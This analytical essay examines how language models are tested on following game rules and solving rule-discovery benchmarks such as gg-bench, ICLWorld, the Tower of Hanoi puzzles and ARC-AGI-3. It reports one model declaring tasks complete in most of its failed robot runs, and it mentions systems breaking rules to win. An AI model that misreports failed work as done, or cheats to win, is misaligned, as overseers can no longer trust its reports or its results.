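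Verma and colleagues discarded many of the games because they crashed, needed too much computation, or ran for more than 100 moves or an hour and a half. They then trained an opponent for each remaining game through self-play, as with AlphaZero. Training lasted a million steps, with a reward of 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. In matches, the opponent chose each move by Monte Carlo tree search, simulating 100 continuations.

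A game also had to be winnable. Verma and colleagues saved copies of the opponent at four stages of training and played them against one another. They kept a game only if one copy beat another more than 80% of the time, and they used the losing copy as the language models' opponent. Each language model played each of the remaining 126 games thirty times.

On average, Llama 3.3 70B won 7.4% of its games, GPT-4o-mini 7.6%, GPT-4o 8.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5%. The reasoning models did much better, with o3-mini at 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 at 32.5% and o1 at 36.3%.

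Verma and colleagues gave the models a list of valid moves each turn and asked again if a model chose something else, so the win rates measure how well the models played, not whether they followed the rules. Most of GPT-4o's failures were ordinary defeats, and only a small share were due to invalid moves.

No gg-bench scores for 2026 models seem to be public. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) found a similar divide in arcade-style games. Models without step-by-step reasoning almost never won, while Gemini 3 Flash won 80% or 100% of its attempts at most of the games that any model could win. *GENSTRAT* (2026) includes GPT-6 Astra among the players of its fifty games, but it scores models against each other, and Astra faced at most three opponents in any game. Neither result shows how a current model would do on gg-bench.

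Verma and colleagues used a plagiarism detector to compare the generated games' programs with each other and found a median similarity of 0.41, against 0.72 for known plagiarized code. This shows that the games differed from one another, but not that they differed from published games. When GPT-4o wrote the rulebooks instead of o1, only ten of 1,000 games passed the filters, and eight of those were almost identical to tic-tac-toe. The o1 games are more varied, but one of them, Elemental Clash, is rock-paper-scissors with spells and hit points.

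A model that writes games draws on much the same text as the models that will play them, so its games are likely to resemble existing ones. The filters may increase this resemblance by favouring games that are simple to program. Number games rose from 20% of the collection to 37% after filtering, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%. Another concern is that o1 both wrote the games and won the most. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was within the margin of error, so there is no sign that writing the games helped it, but it would be safer to use games that the tested model didn't write.

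Verma and colleagues have released the games, so later models may train on them. Their solution is to generate a new set whenever necessary. Models won't have trained on those exact games, but the new games may be just as conventional as the old ones.

### Writing a game by hand or renaming an old one

A person can also invent a game, as Lucca did with hexfolk, and keep it secret until the test. The tester then knows when the rules were invented and can include some that contradict what players of similar games would expect. But inventing a good game takes time, and a test based on one or two games may depend heavily on a single confusing rule. The game also stops being new once its rules are public, since any later model that does well at it may have been trained on text about it.

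Renaming an old game takes less effort. In *Boardwalk*, Becker, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) gave false names and unusual pieces to six popular games and six obscure ones. Tic-tac-toe became Peridot, with A and V in place of X and O. They had three language models write programs that implemented the rules. This is a different task from playing legally, but it also depends on reading the rules.

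The models produced error-free programs in 38.9% of 108 attempts. The popular games made up half of the attempts and 55.8% of the error-free programs. This might mean that renaming hid most of the advantage of familiarity, or that the popular games were harder to program. No model wrote an error-free program for Nine Men's Morris, one of the popular games, probably because its board doesn't fit a rectangular grid. Becker and colleagues did not measure the games' complexity or repeat the test with the real names, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

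Renaming a game doesn't make its rules new, because the game's structure is still visible. A model that reads about two players trying to get three marks in a row on a three-by-three grid doesn't need the name "tic-tac-toe" to recognize the game. Renaming can, however, prevent the model from recalling a program it associates with the original name.

Recognizing an old game under new names is a useful ability in itself. Abhijit Mahabal, a computer scientist, described to o1 a version of chess in which knights and bishops swap both their starting squares and their moves. This is ordinary chess with the two names swapped. In the conversation that Mind Matters published, o1 missed this and praised the game's fresh complexity. Wu and colleagues swapped only the starting squares, which did change the game. A critic who confused the two versions could report that a system had failed to follow new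 rules when the rules were old.

### How new is new enough?

Novelty comes in degrees, and a tester who labels rules only "familiar" or "new" would miss differences in performance. In Wu and colleagues' addition task, GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, but only 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 9 is closer to ordinary base 10 than base 16 is, but programmers use base 16 regularly. GPT-4 was best at placing guitar chords in standard tuning. Among the altered tunings, it did best with the most common one, and its scores generally fell as the others moved further from the standard.

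Invented games vary in the same way. Nearly all have turns, pieces, a board and a way to win, and most also borrow from a genre. It would be unreasonable to demand a game that borrowed nothing, because people use what they already know to learn a new game. Someone opening a rulebook already knows what a turn is and has some idea of what "capture" might mean, and the rulebook's author relies on that. A game with none of these conventions would take people much longer to learn and would no longer test the ability that critics say people have and AI systems lack.

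Borrowed rules are a problem only when a player can guess them without reading them. If an experienced player of the genre would assume that pieces cannot share a square, a model that keeps them apart may not have used the stated rule. The informative moves are those where the stated rule differs from the usual assumption. Testers should identify these moves before play and report them separately, because a high overall rate of legal moves could come mostly from rules the model could have guessed.

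Testers can also measure guessing directly with a no-rule control, as Liu and colleagues did for ICLWorld. If a model does nearly as well without the rules, its success is weak evidence that it read them. *DiG-bench* (2026) made a related comparison with games whose rules players normally have to discover. It gave models a summary of the rules but no strategy advice, and the results were consistent with rule discovery being a main source of difficulty. That result would be unlikely if the models had known the rules from training.

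Language models have read about far more games than any person has played, so a game that is new to a human player may be less new to the model. This weakens the evidence from a success more than the evidence from a failure, because a model that breaks rules similar to ones it has read about has failed despite that exposure. Failure is also weaker evidence when a rule contradicts the model's habits, since past exposure then makes failure more likely.

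The most common illegal move in hexfolk, training a unit in an occupied city, does not seem to be such an exception. Many strategy games allow only one unit per tile, so the rule against this move should have been easy to accept. The two models may instead have lost track of which cities were occupied, which neither the game's novelty nor a conflicting habit would explain.

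## Find out which part of the task failed

The two models playing hexfolk did not have to remember which cities were occupied, because the harness described the position again before every decision. They kept trying to train units in occupied cities anyway, even though they had also been given the rule against it. The same error in Lucca's pilot games may have had a different cause. Attempts to train in an occupied city made up 150 of the 239 illegal moves in those games, but the prompt had not included the rule. Lucca added it before the real games. A critic who saw only the pilot results might have blamed the models for breaking a rule they had not been given.

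To comply with a rulebook, a system has to perceive the position, find the rules that apply, keep track of the position as it changes, and produce an action that the rules allow. Something then has to carry out that action, and to win, the system must also choose well among its legal actions. A failure at any of these steps can look like an inability to follow rules, but only some of them support the critics' argument:

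| Step | Example of a failure | Does it support the rulebook argument? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the position | Miscounting the pieces in a picture | No, though it may count against AGI for other reasons |
| Finding the relevant rule | Overlooking an exception on a later page | Yes, if people can find it in the same rulebook |
| Tracking the state | Moving a piece that the opponent captured earlier | Partly |
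| Producing a legal action | Moving diagonally when the rule and position plainly forbid it | Yes, more directly than anything else |
| Carrying out the action | Dropping the piece, or leaving out a bracket | No |
| Choosing well | Losing with legal moves | No, except in a test like Chaudhri's that also demands mastery |

State tracking is a borderline case. A player who understands every rule but forgets where the pieces are will still break the rules. This counts as evidence against general intelligence if people can do the same task without notes, but it is a failure of memory, and a harness that restates the position may fix it. Marcus infers from illegal chess moves that the AI lacks a model of the board, which is a claim about state tracking.

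### Reading the board

A system that misreads the board will break rules that it understands. In *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures of tabletop games. Their benchmark, LudoBench, is unrelated to the one of the same name about the board game Ludo. They staged scenes from five published games, including Catan and Carcassonne, and wrote 638 questions about the scenes. Models received the rulebook as text, as pictures of its pages, or not at all.

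The questions have three levels. In Kingdomino, where players build a kingdom from tiles, a perception question might be "How many crowns are visible?" A rules question might be "What is the kingdom's score?" Answering it requires knowing that each group of matching squares scores its size times its number of crowns. An optimization question might be "Which new tile would add the most points?"

Three students who play such games as a hobby, and who could consult the rulebook, correctly answered 96.7% of the perception questions, 89.1% of the rules questions and 82.2% of the optimization questions. The nine models averaged about 63%, 36% and 8%.

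The 36% is a poor measure of how well the models follow rules, because the average includes runs without a rulebook, while the students always had one. The models also got more than a third of the simple perception questions wrong, so many of their wrong answers about rules probably began with a miscount. The games are well known, so the rules were not new. The newest models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. LudoBench is good evidence that models of that time struggled to read a crowded table, but much weaker evidence that they could not follow a rulebook.

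A tester can separate the two problems by describing the same position in words. If the errors disappear, the rules did not cause them.

### Finding and obeying many rules

Kingdomino's rulebook has four pages and about 35 rules, while the rulebook for Pax Renaissance, the most complex game in LudoBench, has 44 pages and about 247 rules. A player has to find the few that matter for the current move. Peper and colleagues expected illustrated rulebooks to help, since people learn from diagrams and worked examples, but the models often did worse with them than with plain text. The models frequently stuck too closely to the examples and failed to apply them to other positions.

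Obeying many rules at once is a different problem. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 simple rules. Five of the rules never changed and covered such things as the word count, the first word and the closing sentence. The others each required or prohibited a particular word. A program checked every rule, and an essay was perfect only if it broke none of them:

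| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

No model wrote a perfect essay when given 120 or 160 rules. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but Eliav cites two earlier studies that found a similar decline.

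The models follow individual rules more reliably than these percentages suggest. If Claude Sonnet 5 had a 96.5% chance of following each of forty rules, independently of the others, about 24% of its essays would have been perfect, which is what Eliav found. At the same rate, about 6% of its eighty-rule essays, or nine of 160, would have been perfect, but none were. So the model probably also became less reliable on each rule as the list grew, though the mix of rules changed too.

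The decline doesn't apply directly to board games, because an essay has to satisfy all eighty rules, while only a handful of the 247 in Pax Renaissance are likely to affect any one move. Eliav's results are more relevant to jobs in which dozens of policies apply to the same document, and therefore to economic definitions of AGI.

Some of the failures had little to do with understanding the rules. With forty rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash's compliance rate was 18.1 percentage points lower when the rules came as a paragraph than when they came as a plain list. Many of its failed responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's own checking. In 43 responses from the Qwen models, leaked planning text or a second copy of the essay obscured one that followed the rules. Eliav extracted and rescored those essays, which would otherwise have counted as failures to follow instructions.

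### Tracking the state

One way to test state tracking is to give a model a series of moves and ask for the resulting position. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, by Maciej Świechowski and two colleagues, did this with 35 games written in Game Description Language, which makes the correct position unambiguous.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was the best of the four models tested. Given a position and a move, it described the next position without error 95.6% of the time, and it gave a complete and correct list of legal moves 83.9% of the time. Its success rate fell to 73.4% when it had to work out the position after five moves, and to 65.3% when it also had to choose the moves itself.

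Small errors adding up would explain much of the fall over five moves. If each step had independently been right 95.6% of the time, about 80% of the final positions would have been correct. The actual figure was somewhat lower, possibly because the model also had to derive the starting position from the rules.

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a perfect list of legal moves for only 15% of chess positions, but it might still play legally in the other 85%. A position often has thirty or more legal moves, and leaving out one spoils the list, whereas a player needs to find only one.

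A formatting error can also look like a failure to track the position. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right position after five moves only 30% of the time, while the generally weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time. Świechowski and colleagues also measured how much each answer overlapped with the correct one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average overlap was 30% too. That average would have been much higher if its wrong answers had misplaced only a piece or two. The other 70% of its answers probably scored zero because the program could not read them. Świechowski and colleagues report that the model repeatedly used invalid syntax in this game even though it had identified the relevant facts.

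Other mistakes did involve the rules. Pieces in battlebrushes move only up, down, left or right, but models sometimes moved them diagonally. The rule for legal moves refers to "adjacent" squares and a separate rule defines the term, so the models may have failed to look up the definition. The written rules of another game, farmers, contain an oversight that makes players lose some of their goods when they acquire another type. The models let players keep the goods, as many humans probably would. This is more sensible but wrong under the rules as written.

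Świechowski and colleagues then replaced the meaningful names in the games. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate over five moves fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings, and to 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. With generic labels such as "term1", the drop was 8.9 points after one move and 18.1 points after ten. Familiar names evidently help a model keep track of a game, but the model could often apply the rules without them.

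### Illegal moves in chess

Chess programs have checked legality for decades, so chess is a convenient place to measure how often current models produce an illegal action. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, lists what appear to be these legal-move rates as of late 2026:

| Model and reasoning setting | Games | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 51 | 99.7% |
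| Gemini 3.6 Flash (medium) | 30 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 14 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (high) | 4 | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 11 | 98.2% |

Before each move, the benchmark gives the model the position, a simple drawing of the board and the moves so far, so the model doesn't have to track the state from memory. After an illegal move, the model gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from only four games, so it may reflect two or three illegal moves.

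Even the lowest of these rates is far better than the o3 games that Marcus discussed would suggest, in which the model made an illegal move after four or six moves. But ordinary games begin with many familiar positions. GPT-5 made illegal moves in more than 10% of unfamiliar positions, which suggests that an average over whole games can hide a weakness in unusual positions. A fair report would give a separate rate for positions that the model is unlikely to have seen.

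The improvement has been fairly recent. When The Spectator covered a 2025 exhibition tournament between leading models, it found it notable that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that many leading models still struggled to complete games against a weak opponent, though models trained to reason before answering did clearly better than the others.

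Another set of chess results is much worse, but it is second-hand. *ChessBench* (2026) is a summary that the chatbot Claude wrote in July 2026 from the results of a different chess benchmark. It reports that a Claude Opus model made legal moves only 8% of the time, and 73% when it was given a list of them. The summary treats this as evidence that the model lacks an adequate picture of the board. If the figures are right, that cannot be the whole explanation, because a player who has the list can move legally without looking at the board. More than a quarter of the moves were still illegal with the list, so the model must have ignored it, misread it or written its answer in an unacceptable form.

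The 98% rate of invalid moves in hexfolk is similarly ambiguous, because Lucca's count includes moves that the referee could not parse. But formatting can't explain most of the larger model's errors, since three quarters of them were attempts to train in an occupied city. It might explain more of the smaller model's errors.

### Knowing a rule and acting on it

A model may know a rule and still fail to apply it. Liu and colleagues built ICLWorld, published in November 2026, partly to measure this gap. It has 160 tasks, of which 110 involve using a computer and 50 involve moving objects with a simulated two-armed robot. The researchers created the software and the 630 demonstration videos themselves so that models could not have seen them in training.

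Each task has three versions with the same goal and starting situation but different rules. In one task, the model must rewrite three notifications to customers. The version determines whether it must put only the first letter in lower case, put only the first letter in upper case, or capitalize every word. A robot task requires loading four coloured blocks into a box, in a different order for each version. A model that acts out of habit instead of following the rules can satisfy at most one version of a task.

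As a control, Liu and colleagues also gave three models the goal without the rule. The models succeeded on 2.7% to 8.1% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The few successes were lucky guesses. In a Minesweeper task, for instance, one model opened the first safe cell in reading order, which happened to be the cell that the missing rule required. Success in ICLWorld is therefore good evidence that a model used the rule.

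The easiest computer tasks come closest to testing compliance alone, because the model only has to apply the rule to several items in one application. When given unfamiliar rules in writing, the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed 97.2% and 88.9% of these tasks. On the hardest tasks, where the rule is one part of a long job across several applications, the rates fell to 59.5% and 51.4%. Liu and colleagues graded difficulty by how much work a task required, not by how hard its rule was, so the extra work probably caused much of the fall.

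The multiple-choice questions about the rules give a more direct comparison. GPT-6 Astra answered more than 97% of them correctly but completed only 57.7% of the matching computer runs and 19.6% of the robot runs. Liu and colleagues asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so the answer could not affect the run.

Length and difficulty don't fully explain the computer failures. If they did, GPT-6 Astra should have done about equally well on all three versions of the same tasks. It completed 18 of the 37 tasks under each of the first two rules and 28 under the third, but only 14 tasks under all three rules. Some rules may have been harder to carry out, but that seems unlikely in a task about labelling the difficulty of programming problems. Models followed a rule based on the number of examples on the screen more often than one based on whether the problem's ID was odd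 or even. Both rules are easy to carry out, but only the first is one that a person might guess from looking at the screen.

Partial credit supports the same conclusion. A failed run on a computer task could earn credit if the model applied the rule correctly to some items, or correctly completed the part of a longer job that involved the rule. Only 27% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs earned any. In the rest, the model either applied the rule wrongly or never finished the part that involved it. Some of these failures support the critics' argument, because the model had the rule, could identify it in a question and was using an interface that it usually handled well.

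### Motor control in the robot tasks

The robot results are weaker evidence that models fail to follow rules, because a model may fail by misjudging a distance instead. With written rules, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 26.0% of all the robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 24.0%, and no other model exceeded 12%. The models see the scene through one camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist, and they press on-screen buttons to move or rotate each arm and to open or close its gripper. They aren't given the exact positions of objects, so they have to judge distances from the pictures.

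Most of GPT-6 Astra's trouble seems to come from motor control and the visual judgement it requires. The model gave up in 76% of the robot tasks it failed, which suggests that it had detected that it had not done what the rule required. In one run, it had to load four blocks into a box in a particular order. It answered the question about the order correctly and started with the right block, but could not get the block to settle into place. After several attempts to pick the block up again, it gave up and reported that it could not correct the block's position.

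Claude Opus 5.5's failures are harder to diagnose. It declared the task complete in 56% of its failed robot runs. Liu and colleagues think models make this mistake because they misjudge the final scene in the camera views, but a model that had applied the wrong rule would also declare success.

ICLWorld does not show exactly how much of the robot gap is due to motor control, because it lacks a version of each task in which the unusual rule doesn't matter. In the block task, for example, a tester could accept the blocks in any order. If a model failed that version as often as the original, motor control would explain the whole gap. The no-rule control doesn't serve this purpose because it hides the rule from the model but still requires the result to obey it.

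Until someone runs such a control, the robot results should carry little weight in the rulebook argument. They may still matter a great deal under a definition of AGI that requires physical skill.

### Playing legally and playing well

A system can also follow every rule and still play terribly, as the two small language models did when the hexfolk harness allowed only legal moves. Lucca had predicted they would beat the random player, but they won only 10% and 2% of their games.

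The two models seem to have lost partly because they did too little. They took an average of 0.9 and 0.4 actions before ending a turn, while the random player took 2.8. The models left their units at home and their money unspent. But that can't be the whole reason, because another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, took 2.7 actions per turn and still won only 30% of its games against the random player, which won 40%.

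Lucca also checked whether the order of the options affected the results, since "end turn" always came last in the list. Shuffling the list for two models made no clear difference. Two other systems, which rank the available options instead of writing text, beat the random player in 80% and 100% of their games. All these systems made only legal moves, but their win rates against the same opponent ranged from 2% to 100%.

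People who know the rules also choose badly. Epoch AI, a research institute, asked chess players to find the best move in a set of difficult positions. Most had official ratings between 1700 and 2400, making them strong club players or better, but even the two highest scorers found the best move only 75% of the time. The players who scored lower could still follow the rules of chess.

A system that can follow a rule may also break it to help itself win. This is a serious fault, but it isn't an inability to follow rules.

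### Errors over a long game

A system can look better or worse depending on whether a test reports errors per move or per game. If each move has an independent probability *p* of being legal, a player will make *n* moves without a violation with probability *p* to the power *n*. For a player who makes fifty moves in a game, raising the rate of legal moves from 99% to 99.9% raises the share of games without a violation from about 60% (0.99^50) to about 95% (0.999^50).

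On the chess leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra appears to make legal moves 99.2% of the time. At that rate, it would finish about 67% of fifty-move games without an illegal move. A critic who says the model breaks the rules in a third of its games and a defender who says more than 99% of its moves are legal would therefore be describing the same performance.

The calculation also works in reverse. If half of a system's fifty-move games contain no violation, about 98.6% of its moves are legal. Readers can therefore compare a test that reports the share of games without violations with one that reports the share of legal moves, if both give the length of the games.

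Real errors are rarely independent, however. In chess, illegal moves are much more common when the player is in check, and a model that gets one rule wrong may break it every time it comes up. If 1% of all moves are illegal but they all fall in a tenth of the games, 90% of games are clean, instead of the 60% expected if errors were independent. The average rate per move is the same in both cases, but clustered errors suggest a particular weakness that a tester could look for.

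One error in state tracking can also cause several violations. If a system fails to register that its bishop was captured, it may try to move that bishop several times, and each attempt will count as a violation. Testers should therefore record the first violation in each game separately, along with the rule it broke and the position as the system had tracked it.

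## Separate inability from the conditions of the test

A model that loses track of the board may lack the ability to follow it, or the harness may have deleted the model's notes. Both problems produce the same illegal moves, but only the first is a fault in the model. A tester has to change the conditions and run the test again to tell them apart.

### Competence and performance

The idea comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. Most English speakers know the grammar behind "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped", but they stumble over the sentence because it overloads their memory. They manage "The mouse the cat bit escaped" well enough, and with a pencil and a minute to think, they can work out from the longer sentence that the dog chased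 the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse escaped.

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist, applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). People and machines often take the same test under different limits, and those limits may explain a difference in their scores. For example, image-recognition software labels some pictures as objects when people see only meaningless patterns. But the software has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who have to choose from such a list often pick the same label. Firestone recommended giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

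This distinction is easy to abuse, because people can blame any failure on the test conditions and claim that the system had the competence. That claim counts as evidence only if they name the obstacle before the retest and the system then succeeds without it.

Suppose a defender says a model moved its piece across the river only because the harness never restated where the river was. A tester can add the river's position to every prompt and run the games again. If the illegal crossings stop, the defender was right. If they continue, the defender may blame the wording of the rules, then the length of the prompt, then some other setting. Each of these is worth testing once, but if the defender offers a new explanation after every failure, no result could disprove the claim that the model can follow the rule.

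The retest must also leave the task intact. The numbered list of legal moves in hexfolk changed the task, because the game engine had already applied the rules for the models. Restating the position is a fairer way to help, since the player still has to work out which moves are legal.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. These models work through a problem in text before they answer. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers along a line, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying people across a river. The researchers stated the rules in the prompts and used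 a program to check every move, but the Tower of Hanoi is far too well known for its rules to count as new.

The models solved small versions of the puzzles and failed almost completely at larger ones. Claude solved the seven-disc Tower of Hanoi less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc version almost never, according to Marcus's essay *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* OpenAI's o3-mini did no better.

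Small errors adding up would not produce such a sudden drop. To move eight discs, a player moves the top seven out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the seven back on top of it. A player who moves seven discs correctly 80% of the time should therefore manage eight about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

In one condition, Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so the models only had to follow the steps. Mirzadeh told Marcus that this did not help their performance at all. The trouble must therefore have been in carrying out the steps, tracking the discs or writing out the answer. This rules out the defence that the models understood the rules but couldn't find the solution.

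*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Alex Lawsen wrote with the chatbot Claude, argues that the problem was writing out the answer. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, or 255 for eight discs and 32,767 for fifteen. The Apple researchers allowed about 64,000 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) per answer. If each move takes roughly ten tokens, a complete list exceeds the limit from about thirteen discs on. Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, and reported that they did well.

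Lawsen was right about the tallest towers, where a model had no room to write out a correct answer. But as Marcus replied, the models had already failed at eight discs, where the solution takes 255 moves and fits easily within the output limit. Lawsen's retest also changed the task by asking for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, when the Apple researchers had asked models to carry out the steps. Such programs are common on the web, so a model can reproduce one without being able to carry out its steps.

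Lawsen's other objection was to the river puzzle, in which several actors and their agents have to cross by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't all get across. The study included such cases, so a model that correctly said there was no solution would have been marked wrong. Those failures are no evidence against the models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves, so the impossible cases don't explain all the failures on this puzzle.

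Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only river puzzles that have a solution, models solved some with more than a hundred pairs. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the solution in stages rather than all in one answer, but the models still struggled at around eight discs. Removing the proposed obstacle therefore restored success only in the river puzzle.

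Many people also fail with eight discs, and Marcus concedes that this weakens the paper's argument. He answers that an AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable goal, but it goes beyond his 2022 definition of AGI, which a system could meet by being about as reliable as a person. He adds that people fail because they lack memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a machine with gigabytes of it. But a model can't write notes directly to that memory. It has to keep track of the discs through the text in its conversation, which can become long and confusing.

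Mirzadeh's own answer avoids this problem. He told Marcus that the researchers had read the models' written reasoning and judged the process not to be logical. They weren't arguing that people have no limits. Their claim is about how the models went wrong, and it could be true even if people failed just as often.

Two readers commented under Marcus's essay that chatbots had solved the puzzle for them with eight and nine discs. One added that it worked at off-peak times but not at busy ones. Neither anecdote proves much, but if the one about busy times is accurate, the service was limiting the model's performance at those times, and someone who tested it only then would have reported an inability that depended on the time of day.

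### How ARC-AGI-3 keeps score

Test conditions made a much larger difference in ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules, so a low score doesn't show that a system broke a rule it had been given.

ARC-AGI-3 scores are easy to misread because they are not the share of games that a model solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level compares the number of actions the AI took with a human baseline:

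`level score = (human actions / AI actions)²`

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Taking fewer actions than the baseline earns no bonus. The score counts only actions that change the game, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower it. Later levels carry more weight because they require a deeper understanding of the game.

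Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything until something works. It also means that a score of 25% could reflect quite different failures. A model could have finished every level with twice as many actions as the baseline, or finished a few levels efficiently and got stuck on the rest.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people had solved all 135 of its games without instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest AI score, at 0.37%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, and Grok 4.20 scored zero. The foundation planned to stop an AI at five times the human count. If that limit applies to actions, a model that finished every level would score at least 4%, so these models must have left many levels unfinished. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports similarly low scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for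 Opus 4.7.

### What the official harness threw away

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026, far above any earlier OpenAI model but still apparently very low. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto misread the score as the share of games solved and asked how a model that could work on unsolved mathematical problems solved fewer than one in ten games that ordinary people could beat. Alberto also assumed that the cause of the low score lay in the model.

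In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the harness discarded all of the model's private reasoning after each action. The model still had its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch every turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, so the model lost its earliest moves too.

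Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarizes a conversation that gets too long instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as much output text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official harness.

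This is a fair appeal to performance, because Bigio and Sanders identified a specific obstacle, removed it, and got a much higher score. The settings contain no information about the games and only preserve or summarize what the model has already seen and thought. But the model still did worse than the average human tester, who OpenAI estimates would have scored about 48%. Bigio and Sanders report the final score only with both settings on, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in a higher score.

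Press reports sometimes compared 38.3% with 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement by making it look about fivefold. The 7.8% comes from a set of games that ARC Prize does not publish in full, while the 38.3% comes from the public games, where the score under the official harness was 13.3%. The settings therefore roughly tripled the score, as OpenAI's title says.

### One model, two scores

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra under both kinds of conditions. Its Standard harness offers every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

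| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than in any run with the Standard harness. Its best run with the adapter also cost less than its best run without it ($18,817 versus $26,098). The model evidently needs much less reasoning on each turn when it can reuse its earlier work.

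Oddly, in the Standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps, when it couldn't reason privately, it put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness kept. If so, that would be further evidence that the model's difficulty was in keeping its ideas from one turn to the next.

Either score can mislead someone who doesn't know the conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, noted that many people compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Under that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement and can't be due to the Provider Adapter.

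ARC Prize says that the two harnesses are useful for answering different questions, but also that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard one. There is some reason to give Astra's score with that harness more weight when judging whether it is an AGI. The Standard harness gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, and deciding what to write down is part of being an intelligent agent. A person with a failing memory can get through the day with a good notebook, and a model that couldn't use one well would have a real weakness.

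ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember why they had made their last move and what they planned to do next. The Standard harness erases the model's thoughts between moves, and Firestone argues that such a difference in conditions can distort a comparison between people and machines. The Standard harness is better for comparing models with one another because it treats them alike, but the Provider Adapter seems fairer for judging whether a model can discover rules as people do.

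ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was an AGI, even though it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, which makes them much simpler than most real-world situations.

### The reported 100%

In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and that ARC Prize had confirmed the score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November. This single entry covers two versions of the model, Astra and Sol, and doesn't specify the harness, the set of games or the reasoning effort.

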